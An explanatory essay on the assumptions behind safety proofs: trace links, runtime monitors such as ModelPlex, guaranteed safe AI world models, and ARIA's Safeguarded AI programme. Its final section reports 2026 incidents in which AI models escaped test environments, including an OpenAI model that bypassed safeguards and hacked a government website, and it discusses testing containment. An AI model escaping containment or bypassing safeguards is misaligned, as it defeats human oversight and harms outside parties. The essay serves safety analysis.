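The Good-Turing estimate gives a single probability for everything unseen, without naming any of it. McCarthy doubted that probability could solve the qualification problem because people don't assign probabilities to possibilities they have not yet thought of, such as a bridge or a sea monster, but the estimate does not require them to.

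It has limits of its own:

- The conditions must stay the same. A summer of test drives gives no estimate for snow.
- The sorting affects the result. Recording "wet leaves" and "wet paint" as two kinds instead of one "slippery surface" can increase N₁.
- The estimate concerns how often new kinds appear, not how many remain or how dangerous they are.
- Very low rates need an enormous amount of data. The target for head-on collisions on the Flushing line was less than one in a billion hours. With even one kind of surprise seen once, a fleet would need a billion hours before the estimated rate of new kinds fell to that level. If no kind has occurred exactly once, the formula gives zero, which nobody should believe.

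### Restricting use and searching for unknown hazards

Developers can also reduce the number of assumptions that matter by limiting the conditions under which a system may operate. An operational design domain is the set of conditions an automated system is designed for, such as motorways in daylight below 100 km/h. In the Warsaw example, the domain might exclude runways with standing water, which would make it explicit that the proof does not cover them.

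If the domain is defined by a list of prohibited conditions, everything else is allowed, including conditions nobody thought of. A list of permitted conditions is safer, but only for the properties it mentions. For example, "dry asphalt, in daylight" excludes snow and night but does not limit crosswinds.

Someone or something also has to notice when the system leaves its domain. For example, the crew at Warsaw landed faster than their airline's manual allowed. Rain can start while a car is on the motorway, so the car needs a way to detect it and a safe response.

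ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022, covers hazards that occur although nothing has broken, for example when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sunlight. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers change the design or restrict its use to address known hazards, and search for unknown ones through simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads. They also set a limit on acceptable risk and gather evidence that the risk from the remaining hazards falls below it. They can start from the minimum list of assumptions about other road users in IEEE 2846.

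This approach accepts that the list will never be complete and makes someone responsible for what it omits. But the evidence about unknown hazards comes from tests, so it has the same weaknesses as the Good-Turing estimate. The test routes must resemble the roads where customers will drive, and rare hazards may not appear in any practical amount of testing.

### Monitoring the assumptions while the system runs

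Another approach is to check, during operation, whether anything has interfered. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that a safety proof about a model applies to a real system only as far as the model is adequate. ModelPlex is a method for checking this during each run. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start from a theorem of the form

φ → [α*]ψ,

which means that if φ holds at the start, ψ holds after every possible run of the model α, however often it repeats. The model α contains both the choices a controller may make and the physics of its surroundings. A theorem prover turns the model into an arithmetic test on sensor readings. If a run passes the test, the theorem applies to that run.

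One example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds, and f may not exceed (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level and m is the maximum. In the model, the level after t seconds is x + ft. If the level is 0.6 and the flow is 0.1, the level should be 0.8 two seconds later. If the reading is 0.9 instead, the real tank does not match the model.

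This avoids part of the qualification problem, because the check can detect rain, a leaking valve or a second pipe without anyone having listed them. Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks that each chosen flow is one the model allows.
- The model monitor checks that the level changed as predicted.
- The prediction monitor checks, before the controller acts, that the tank would stay safe under any disturbance up to a stated limit.

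In a simulation with a maximum level of 1 and a two-second cycle, the controller monitor rejected an unsafe flow after four seconds. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an extra inflow of 0.05 per second entered the tank. The controller's choice was still allowed, so only the model monitor detected the problem. Both times, the fallback kept the tank from overflowing.

A real monitor also needs some tolerance, because no model is exact. The extra inflow raised the level by 0.1 in one cycle, so a monitor with a tolerance above 0.1 would have missed it. A much smaller tolerance might cause frequent false alarms. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revision, so a monitor could also prompt someone to review an entry in an assumption register.

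The monitor checks only sensor readings. If the level sensor always reads 0.2 too low, the old and new readings are wrong by the same amount, so the change between them still matches the prediction. The tank could then overflow without the monitor reporting a departure. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose state cannot be measured exactly, but a monitor that allows for sensor error presumably needs an assumption about how large the error can be.

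### What happens after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the system can still do something safe. In ModelPlex, the fallback is an action that the proof has shown to be safe in the model, but the alarm means that the real system no longer matches the model. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee safety only if the departure is bounded, for example if no disturbance adds more than a stated amount of water per second. Without a bound, they promise only that the system will try to reduce the risk as early as possible. The bound is a more useful form of the assumption that nothing else interferes, because engineers can measure and dispute it. But it is still an assumption, and a command to close the valve has no effect if the valve is stuck open.

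Two of the accidents show how a fallback can make matters worse. Ariane 5's inertial units detected an error and shut down, because their designers had assumed that the backup would be healthy. Like a model monitor, Hakuto-R's software detected that the measured altitude differed from its own estimate, but it kept the estimate and rejected the correct measurement.

In the textbook account of the Warsaw accident, a monitor for the assumption "if the aircraft is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning" would have to detect whether the aircraft is on the runway, which the wheels were supposed to indicate. Movement with still wheels would not show that the assumption had failed, because it also occurs in normal flight. The designers would need a second source, such as a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. If the altimeter indicated that the aircraft was on the runway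 and the wheels were still, the software would have to choose between the two sources. Allowing reverse thrust could cause a crash if the aircraft was in the air, and withholding it could cause an overrun if the aircraft was on the ground.

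## Experiments on reviewers who work with trace links

Researchers can test whether trace links help by giving people the same documents with and without links and comparing how well they do. Nobody can rerun the reviews of Ariane 5 or the 737 MAX in this way. Researchers have run such experiments on inspecting a design and on changing a program, and have also studied people who check links proposed by a tool. Many of the participants were students, and none had to judge an assumption about the physical world, so the results apply to an auditor's work only by analogy.

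### Inspecting a design

Briand, Falessi and colleagues (2014), in *Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections*, tested whether design slices help inspectors. Nejati and Sabetzadeh's tool extracts these slices by following trace links in designs drawn in SysML, a diagram language for systems engineering. The inspectors were master's students, and the researchers had planted faults in the structure and behaviour of the design, according to *Model-based design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing* (Nejati, 2015). One group received only the design, and the other also received the relevant slices.

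The students had to decide whether the design met its safety requirements. Those with slices decided correctly more often, were uncertain less often and needed less effort. This is the closest anyone has come to testing trace links in an audit, and the result supports using them.

However, a planted design fault creates a mismatch between the requirement and the diagram, and a slice shows the inspector both side by side. A false assumption such as "the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway" need not conflict with any document, so comparing documents would not expose it. The gain in certainty could also do harm in that case, because an inspector who sees a short, tidy slice that satisfies its requirement may be more confident than the evidence about the runway justifies.

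The links do not take much effort to make. In a case study of software that connects control modules to hardware, Nejati reports 65 links for 30 safety-relevant requirements. Modelling took about 40 person-hours, and slicing removed 70 percent of the operations and half of the activity steps that an inspector would otherwise read.

### Changing a program

In *Assessing the effect of requirements traceability for software maintenance*, Mäder and Egyed (2012) gave 52 people real maintenance tasks on two programs that other developers had written. Each program came with trace links for half of the tasks. With links, people were 21 percent faster on average and produced 60 percent more correct solutions.

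Mäder and Egyed's earlier paper, *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability*, seems to describe the same experiment. It explains that all participants used the same navigation tool, so the tool cannot account for the difference. The links also changed how participants moved through the code, and participants benefited without training.

The pair published a larger version, with 71 participants, as *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015). Participants were 24 percent faster with links and produced 50 percent more correct solutions. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend on problem-solving rather than programming skill. According to itemis, a company that sells traceability software, the participants worked on 461 tasks in total, drawn from a set of eight: four real bug reports for GanttProject, a scheduling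 program, and four changes to iTrust, a medical records system. itemis also reports that the researchers graded each solution as incorrect, partly correct or fully correct. Since the two experiments have the same design and similar results, the 71 people may include the original 52, so it would be unwise to count the papers as independent confirmations.

Like auditors, the participants did not know the code beforehand. But their task was to find the right place in a large program, and a link from a requirement to its code leads to that place or close to it. An auditor who follows a link to the assumption that both main legs carry weight still has to find out that the assumption fails in a crosswind, and no link leads to that fact unless someone recorded the evidence.

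### Links and defects in real projects

Experiments last an hour or two, so Mäder and Patrick Rempel also looked at finished software, as Mäder (2015) summarises in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*. For each component in medium to large open-source projects, they measured how far the existing links supported a particular development activity and compared this with the component's number of defects. The relationship was statistically significant, and Mäder concludes that traceability improves software quality.

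The data alone cannot establish that. A developer who records links carefully may also test carefully, and a component with a stable purpose is easier both to link and to get right. Researchers could deal with some of this by following the same components over time to see whether defects fall after a team starts recording links. Even then, the defect count would include a false assumption only if it had caused a reported failure.

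Links in safety-critical projects are often worse than those an experimenter would prepare. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes an analysis of the trace data that companies sent to the US Food and Drug Administration for medical device approval. All the companies tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some paths and individual links were missing, some links were redundant, and others connected items at the wrong level of detail, which made their purpose hard to understand.

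Nejati reports a similar problem from certification meetings at suppliers of maritime and energy systems. Links were missing or hard to identify, and the most pressing gaps were between safety requirements and software design. Rempel says such gaps arise partly because teams often add links as an afterthought. An engineer who links a clause to an assumption two years after writing the clause has to reconstruct the reason, and may choose whichever assumption looks most suitable.

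### Checking links that a tool proposes

One remedy is to have a tool propose links and a person check them. The tool usually compares the wording of two documents. Researchers judge its links by precision and recall, which also suit assumptions proposed by a language model.

In *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues studied 84 students at two American universities. Each student received a proposed traceability matrix for a small program that formats Java code. The researchers had agreed that 23 of the 544 possible links between the program's 32 requirements and 17 tests were correct. They controlled how accurate each student's starting matrix was. Students worked with a tracing program or on paper, usually for about an hour, and then submitted a final matrix.

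The table groups the students by their starting matrix, with 50 percent as the boundary between low and high. Changes are in percentage points. F2 combines precision P and recall R in one score, 5 / (4/R + 1/P), which gives recall more weight.

| Starting matrix | Students | Change in precision | Change in recall | Change in F2 | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | +38 | +34 | +36 | 65% |
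| Low precision, high recall | 26 | +21 | −11 | +6 | 61% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | −15 | +24 | +11 | 53% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | −2 | −7 | −7 | 64% |

Students made good matrices slightly worse on average and greatly improved poor ones. Dekhtyar and colleagues conclude that a less accurate starting matrix helps people perform better. The last column suggests a less surprising explanation. Starting precision and recall explained 44 percent of the variation in how much recall changed, but none of the variation in final recall. If people finish with about 60 percent of the correct links wherever they start, those who start with fewer must gain links and those who start with more must lose them. Students who began with the best matrices also finished with the highest precision, 73 percent, so a poor start was not an advantage.

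An auditor should worry that good matrices got worse, because the students removed correct links as well as wrong ones. Average recall fell by 24 points, to 45 percent, among the fourteen students who reported checking almost every proposed link, and rose by 5 points among the 62 who reported less checking. Most of the fourteen had started with high recall and so had more to lose, and the students estimated the amount of checking themselves. The pattern still suggests that people who examine links one at a time can persuade themselves to reject correct ones.

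The effort students reported putting into the search for missing links also had no significant effect on recall. Neither did their experience, their confidence or the tool they used. None of the 84 students found all the correct links, but each correct link was found by at least one of them. This is an argument for combining several people's reviews, provided that someone can separate the correct links from everyone's mistakes.

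The study has clear limits, most of them stated in the paper. The participants were students who received extra credit whatever the quality of their work, the study used only one small program, and members of the research team wrote the answer key. Professionals who know the system might do much better. In a separate study, *Effort and Quality of Recovering Requirements-to-Code Traces* (Grünbacher, Graf and Egyed, 2010), 100 people recovered links between requirements and code for two open-source systems. Dekhtyar and colleagues cite it as further evidence that people make mistakes with such links.

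A more accurate tool might still help. In *Do better IR tools improve the accuracy of engineers’ traceability recovery*, Borg and Pfahl (2011) gave eight software researchers printed lists of proposed links between requirements from a NASA project. Four people got lists from one tool and four from another. The first tool's top ten proposals had 50 percent higher recall and 60 percent higher precision than the second's. Everyone had 45 minutes to trace twelve requirements. The experiment was too small to show either that the groups differed or that they performed equally well. Borg and Pfahl also summarise earlier experiments that compared tools with manual work. In one with 30 students, those with a tool were faster and found more correct links but also accepted more wrong ones. In another with 32 students, the tool improved both speed and accuracy.

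In *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful* (2018), Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar changed the interface of a tracing tool to discourage two kinds of behaviour that earlier work had associated with errors. The study was preliminary, and its two groups are hard to compare because many more people dropped out of the comparison group than out of the group with the new interface.

### Links recovered by language models

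Language models can propose links between texts that share few words. *Understanding the Challenges of Deploying Live-Traceability Solutions* (2023) describes SAFA, a tool based on research with BERT, an early language model, and similar models. These models had done well in research, but SAFA's developers ran into difficulties on commercial projects. For example, the models could not consistently achieve the almost perfect recall that many safety-critical fields need.

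The demand makes sense because missing links take so much work to find. Suppose a project has 200 requirements, 300 formal clauses and 500 correct links, and a model finds 95 percent of them. To find the other 25, someone has to search nearly all of the 60,000 possible pairs, which is most of the work the model was meant to save. Such a tool is useful only if people find more links with it than they would alone. Recall measured on the model's output doesn't show whether this happens, because the students in the earlier experiment lost links that their tool had found.

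Current models are far more capable than BERT, so their recall is probably much better. But the NASA requirements that Borg and Pfahl used are public, along with a complete set of correct links, so a model tested on them may have seen the answers in training. People also disagree about which links are correct, which limits how well any model can score against a single answer key.

Another weakness of recovered links for an auditor is that they show which sentence a clause resembles, not necessarily the one the modeller meant. If a modeller wrote the incubator's alarm limits with the desired range in mind, a language model might still link the clause to the alarm requirement, because that is where it belongs. The table would then contain a plausible link that nobody intended. A good model might instead point out that the clause and the requirement disagree, but that is a different task from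 recovering links, and a team would have to ask for it and measure it separately.

### The risk of a complete-looking table

None of these studies measured whether links from formal clauses to assumptions help a reader notice a false or missing assumption, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Such links could plausibly help or hinder the reader.

Links could save auditors time in working out which clause depends on which assumption, leaving them more time to ask whether the assumption is true. The students in Briand's experiment did need less effort with slices.

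On the other hand, a table directs the auditor only to what the modeller thought of. In the spoiler design, the table has rows for A1 to A4. An auditor could examine all four, request evidence for each and feel the job was thorough without ever asking about landings with one wheel in the air. Without a table, the auditor would have to work out what the proof needed, and might think of the crosswind while doing so.

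The evidence for this risk is indirect. Dekhtyar's fourteen thorough checkers did badly because they rejected correct links they were shown, and nobody tested whether they overlooked missing links more often than other people. Their classmates' searches for missing links suggest that extra effort alone may not be enough to counter the risk.

### A fair experiment

An experiment could settle much of this at moderate cost. The researchers would need two formal models of similar size from different fields, for example an incubator and a railway crossing. Each would have a completed proof and about 40 assumptions in ordinary language, with a reason for each. Every participant would receive the same assumptions and reasons, and the version with links would add a table connecting each formal clause to its assumption and to the requirements that depend on it. If only one group received the reasons,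 their effect could not be separated from that of the links.

The researchers would then plant two kinds of fault. To plant a false assumption, they should change the sentence and the formula together, because otherwise a participant could find the fault just by comparing them. They might lower the limit on how fast the incubator's air warms and supply a description of a heater that is clearly too powerful for the new limit.

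Deleting an assumption takes more care, because the proof checker would reveal the gap if the proof used the assumption. The researchers would have to hide the assumption inside a definition, as real modellers do. For example, the incubator model could define "the heater is giving off heat" as "the heat command is on". The assumption that the heating element cools immediately would then disappear from the list, and the proof would still succeed. The table should have no visible gap either.

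Each participant would review one model with links and the other without. Half would have links for the incubator and half for the crossing, and the order would vary. Comparing each participant's two reviews removes much of the effect of differences in skill between reviewers. Participants should be working engineers, some of whom know the equipment, because a student who has never seen a heating element may miss the fault with or without links.

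The researchers have to measure false alarms as well as detections, since a reader who objects to everything finds every fault. Suppose 8 of the 40 assumptions are false and the results are as follows.

| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| False assumptions flagged | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| True assumptions flagged | 4 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| d′ | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The links appear to help, because detection rises from 38 to 63 percent. But false alarms rise from 13 to 31 percent. Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′:

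d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Without links, d′ is −0.32 − (−1.15) = 0.83, and with links it is 0.32 − (−0.49) = 0.81. In this example the links made readers more suspicious but no better at telling false assumptions from true ones.

Deleted assumptions need different scoring because there is no fixed list of assumptions that a reader could wrongly report as missing. Judges who do not know whether a reader had links would decide whether each proposed addition is genuine, and they should also credit real gaps that the researchers had not planted. The researchers should report the number of rejected proposals per review.

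Results for the two kinds of fault must be reported separately, because an average could show no effect if links raise detection of false assumptions and lower detection of deleted ones. Some of Dekhtyar's students used a tracing program that logged their actions, and a similar log could show whether readers with a table spend less time on the rest of the model.

Deleted assumptions will probably determine how many people the experiment needs, since few readers will find them. Suppose the true detection rates are 10 percent with links and 20 percent without. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers need about

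7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² = 196

judgements under each condition. With six deletions in each model, that is 33 people, each of whom reviews both models. The true number would be higher, perhaps 50 or 60, because one person's six judgements are not independent. This is fewer than the 71 who took part in the larger maintenance experiment, although working engineers are harder to recruit.

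If links did narrow attention, another group could test a simple remedy. Its members would receive the same table with an empty row under each requirement, where they would have to write something else that must be true for the requirement to hold.

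## Tracing assumptions in world models for AI safety

A reviewer can read 40 assumptions about an incubator in an afternoon. Some researchers want mathematical guarantees for AI systems that give medical advice or control power grids, and the world models behind such guarantees could contain thousands of assumptions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the best-known version of the idea. They call it guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components:

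- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Their safety specification is closer to what Jackson calls a requirement, because it concerns outcomes such as whether someone gets hurt. The AI system's behaviour corresponds to Jackson's specification, and the world model connects that behaviour to the outcomes, as the assumptions about wheels and sensors did in the Warsaw proof.

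One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The safety specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier would show that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit. If the world model omitted one of the ways a protein can poison a cell, the verifier could approve a sequence that works that way.

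Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification, and to overestimate these effects where feasible. The verifier cannot check this condition, because it works only with what the model contains. They expect AI to automate much of the proving, so most of the human work would be on the world model and the specification.

### Who would audit the world model

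Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers succeeded in building it. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

| Level | World model | What trace links could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the system's design imply the assumptions | Training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Training data and test results |
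| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which developers test against models that people have written | The same, plus the models written by people |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps machine-made, "fully audited by human domain experts" | Evidence for each causal claim |
| 4 | Models proven to be sound simplifications of physical laws | The laws, the proof and data on starting conditions |
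| 5 | None; the safety specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing, as there are no claims about the world |

Domain experts are therefore the auditors at Level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a role to regulators and the public. They write that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state every assumption behind the claim that a system meets society's risk limits, and that a regulator can challenge any of those assumptions. They want AI developers to face the same scrutiny.

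They say much less about how an expert would carry out the audit. They suggest favouring learned theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little error, which would at least give experts something to read. They do not explain what record an expert should leave, or what happens when a toxicologist understands one half of a model and a statistician the other. A sensible start would be a register that lists the source, evidence and owner of each causal claim.

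Their ranking seems too generous to hand-written models, which they place at Level 4 or 5. The textbook assumption that wheels turn when an aircraft moves along the runway was hand-written and the proof needed it, but nobody had derived it from physics, so it belongs at Level 3 at best. They also allow developers to mix levels, for example by modelling sensors rigorously and people loosely. An auditor would then need to know each part's level, since the guarantee is only as good as the weakest part that the proof uses.

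### Written clauses and learned parameters

Developers can link a hand-written clause about wheels to an engineer's note, a test report or the name of an expert. A trained simulator has no such clause. It may have billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and whatever makes it predict that wheels will turn is spread across many of them. Developers can link the parameters as a whole to the training data and to tests, but not an individual parameter to a sentence.

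Links to data and tests can still help. Suppose developers train a simulator on 100,000 recorded landings, and the aircraft aquaplaned in 100 of them. A simulator that always predicts turning wheels is right 99.9 percent of the time, and an auditor who sees only that figure will probably be satisfied. An auditor who suspects aquaplaning can test the simulator on only the wet-runway landings, or, with a different dataset, may discover that there are none. But the auditor has to think of aquaplaning first. If the assumption that the wheels turn is written down as a clause, a pilot who has never thought about the model may object on reading it.

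Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an approach between the two, in which a language model writes the world model as a program that people can read. Each clause can then link to its source, but the link is useful only if the language model relied on that source. If asked for sources afterwards, the language model may supply plausible ones it did not use. A safer procedure is to give it a document and require it to cite a passage for every clause as it writes.

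They also suggest that a learned model could continue training while the system is in use. Each update would change the parameters, so every link from the model to an earlier test would become suspect, and developers would have to repeat the tests.

### How assumptions limit a proved bound

Let H be the event that the system causes harm, and A the event that all the listed assumptions are true. Then

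P(H) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A).

Harm (H) can happen when every assumption is true (A) or when at least one is false (not A). The first case has probability P(H | A) × P(A), which is at most P(H | A). The second has probability at most P(not A).

Suppose the verifier proves that P(H | A) is at most one in a million, and the proof uses 20 assumptions that each fail with probability one in a thousand. The probability that at least one fails is at most 20 × 0.001, or 2 percent. (It is 1.98 percent if they fail independently, and 0.1 percent if they always fail together.) The assumptions can therefore contribute 20,000 times as much to the bound as the proved part, so improving the proof from one in a million to one in a billion would make almost no difference. To bring the second term down to one in a million, developers would need evidence that each assumption fails at most once in 20 million uses.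 With 1,000 assumptions that each fail once in a thousand uses, the sum reaches 100 percent and the bound is useless.

The sum covers only the listed assumptions. Suppose the list omits a twenty-first assumption, which fails in one use out of 20 and always causes harm when it fails. The true risk is at least 5 percent, but the calculation still gives 2 percent. The inequality still holds, but its first term is wrong, because the verifier calculated the one-in-a-million figure in a model where the twenty-first assumption never fails.

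A finer version of the bound tells an auditor where to look first. If Aᵢ is the i-th assumption, the second term can be replaced by the sum of

P(Aᵢ fails) × P(H | Aᵢ fails).

If only one failure in ten leads to harm, the 2 percent falls to 0.2 percent. The probability that a failure leads to harm depends on what else protects people, such as a backup controller that takes over when a runtime monitor detects a departure from the model. To estimate that probability, an auditor needs links from each assumption to the harms that could follow if it fails, and a table of clauses and sources does not include those links.

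Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler formula that treats all the model's errors together. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for *n* steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day, so if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for the day is only about 92 percent. An advantage of this formula is that ε includes errors caused by missing assumptions, but no list of assumptions can justify the value of ε. Developers would have to estimate it by counting how often the model's predictions fail in use.

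Both formulas also need failure rates that apply to the situations the AI system brings about. An AI system that searches for the best plan may find a weak point in a proof by accident, whereas the chance of water on a runway doesn't depend on where the proof is weak. Suppose the world model wrongly rates one plan in a thousand as both safe and exceptionally good. A system that picks plans at random will choose a bad one about once in a thousand times, but a system that compares 10,000 plans and picks the highest-rated will almost certainly choose a bad one. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same problem for safety specifications, which may need to be very accurate if a powerful system optimises against them.

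### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple and should end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

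ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity, although the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

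In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, the programme's current director, Nora Ammann, expects trust to concentrate in specifications and their surrounding assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. She wants tools that help people audit both by revealing hidden assumptions and counterexamples and letting reviewers inspect the origin of particular choices. The planned database for models and proofs would also keep abandoned branches as a record of how each version came about.

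These are goals, and Ammann does not describe a finished tool that links each clause of a world model to its source. A version history would serve a different purpose from an assumption register. It can show when an AI agent changed a limit and that the change followed a failed proof, but an auditor also needs to know what evidence supports the new limit. The history might at least reveal whether the agent changed the limit only to make the proof succeed.

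Such links would be useful in one of the earlier projects, in which a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. Many of the models' clauses presumably began as statements in interviews. Linking each of these clauses to its interview would let an auditor ask whether one warehouse manager's experience holds elsewhere. ARIA does not say whether the team records these links.

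ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and the trusted computing base may contain assumptions that fail in use. It therefore describes eight-week cycles in which the cybersecurity projects test their assumptions directly. A "blue team" builds and verifies a component in six weeks, an independent "red team" with full access to the work spends a week trying to break it, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target.

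A successful attack on a proven component would usually reveal a fault outside the proof. If the red team recorded whether each attack exploited the specification, a written assumption or something nobody had listed, the programme would produce some of the data that accident reports cannot provide. It would be even more useful to count the faults that the blue team's reviewers found by following traceability links before the attack.

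ARIA argues that attacks through code alone have a bounded surface that engineers could, in principle, describe completely. The argument excludes deception of users, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, which ARIA says other defences must deal with. This scope is reasonable, but an organisation that installs a proven component still has to assume that its administrators configure it correctly.

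### Rules that link to sentences

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already sells a system with the kind of link between formal rules and their source text that an auditor of a world model would want. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. A customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and the system turns it into logical rules and variables. In February 2026, AWS announced in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* that customers could review these rules against the original text.

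AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains how the links work:

1. The system splits the document into numbered statements, each containing a single fact, and records the line numbers.
2. For every rule and variable, it lists the statements that support it, explains how they do so and gives an accuracy score from 0 to 1.
3. A coverage score shows how much of the document the rules represent.

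AWS intends the report for experts who cannot read logic. In its example, a rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months of service eligible for parental leave. If the handbook had said "at least 12 months", a personnel manager could compare the two and notice that the rule leaves out someone with exactly 12. The links are therefore good for finding rules that misstate their source.

The coverage score can reveal a sentence that no rule uses. A score of 1 would not show that the rules are complete, because the score does not cover subjects the document never mentions. AWS does not report how often a rule with a high accuracy score is wrong.

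When an employee asks a question, several language models translate the question and the chatbot's answer into logic, and a solver checks the translation against the rules. If the employee works full time and has 18 months of service, the solver confirms the answer "yes, you are eligible". If the employee works part time, the example rule does not settle the question, so the result is "satisfiable", meaning the answer could be true or false. Such a result can reveal a missing rule while the chatbot is in use.

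A missing variable is more dangerous. AWS warns that the system might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable represents whether a note is fake. The system will probably list "fake doctor's note" as a phrase it could not translate, and AWS tells customers to treat such phrases as a warning. The same idea could apply to a world model. If a machine's operators kept mentioning standing water in their reports and the model had no term for water, a program could flag the gap without any information about aquaplaning.

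A company's handbook decides who is eligible for leave, so a rule that matches the handbook is right. This does not hold for a world model, because its source documents only describe the physical world. A clause about whether wheels turn on a flooded runway could match the landing-gear manual, earn a perfect accuracy score and still be false.

### The critics and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He says that even with such rules, developers would find it very difficult to get data about starting conditions that is accurate enough to prove strong guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker makes a similar argument about biology, saying that about 40 percent of human RNA is unknown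 and that the modelling some proposals require is far beyond the state of the art. The speaker welcomes verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of generally capable AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physical laws alone are not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate.

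Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It can describe a person by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. This relies on a weaker assumption than a single prediction would, but it makes the system more cautious. Designers of automated cars face the same choice when they choose a maximum speed to assume for pedestrians. The disagreement is therefore about whether a set can be wide enough to include what people really do and narrow enough for the system to remain useful. The answer probably varies by application. A DNA screening service can tolerate rejecting some harmless orders, but a household robot that allowed for every possible movement of a toddler might be unable to do its work.

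They also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must then be possible. This is less convincing, because a harmful plan has to work along only one path, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. The system's knowledge might also exist only in parameters that nobody can read. They point out elsewhere that the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI system. But people invented the rules of chess, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for toxicology.

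The best defense of world models is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Ordinary testing, for example, assumes that the situations in use will resemble the tests, but a test report may omit this assumption. A regulator can dispute a written assumption about pedestrians more easily than one that nobody stated. But this argument applies only to assumptions written into the model, and a figure such as "one in a million" may lead readers to search less carefully for the others.

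The critics' case is weaker for narrow systems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with targets such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. ARIA has also moved to a narrower target, cybersecurity, although it attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers also rely on assumptions about the world before they release an AI system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases for the most advanced AI systems. A safety case for training or testing a powerful model would normally include the premise that the model cannot reach anything outside its test environment.

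In some of the AI security incidents of 2026, developers at more than one company had wrongly believed that the model's environment was isolated. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, and that an OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

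Isolation is easier to check than most assumptions about the world, because the developer controls the network. A register entry could link the isolation assumption to the network's configuration and to a test where engineers try to break out. Any change to the configuration would mark the link as suspect, and the engineers would repeat the test before the next run. That test would cover only the escape routes the engineers thought of, and a capable model might try others. Letting a model at least as capable as the one being contained attack the network would give stronger evidence, but that test would itself need an environment the attacker could not escape.
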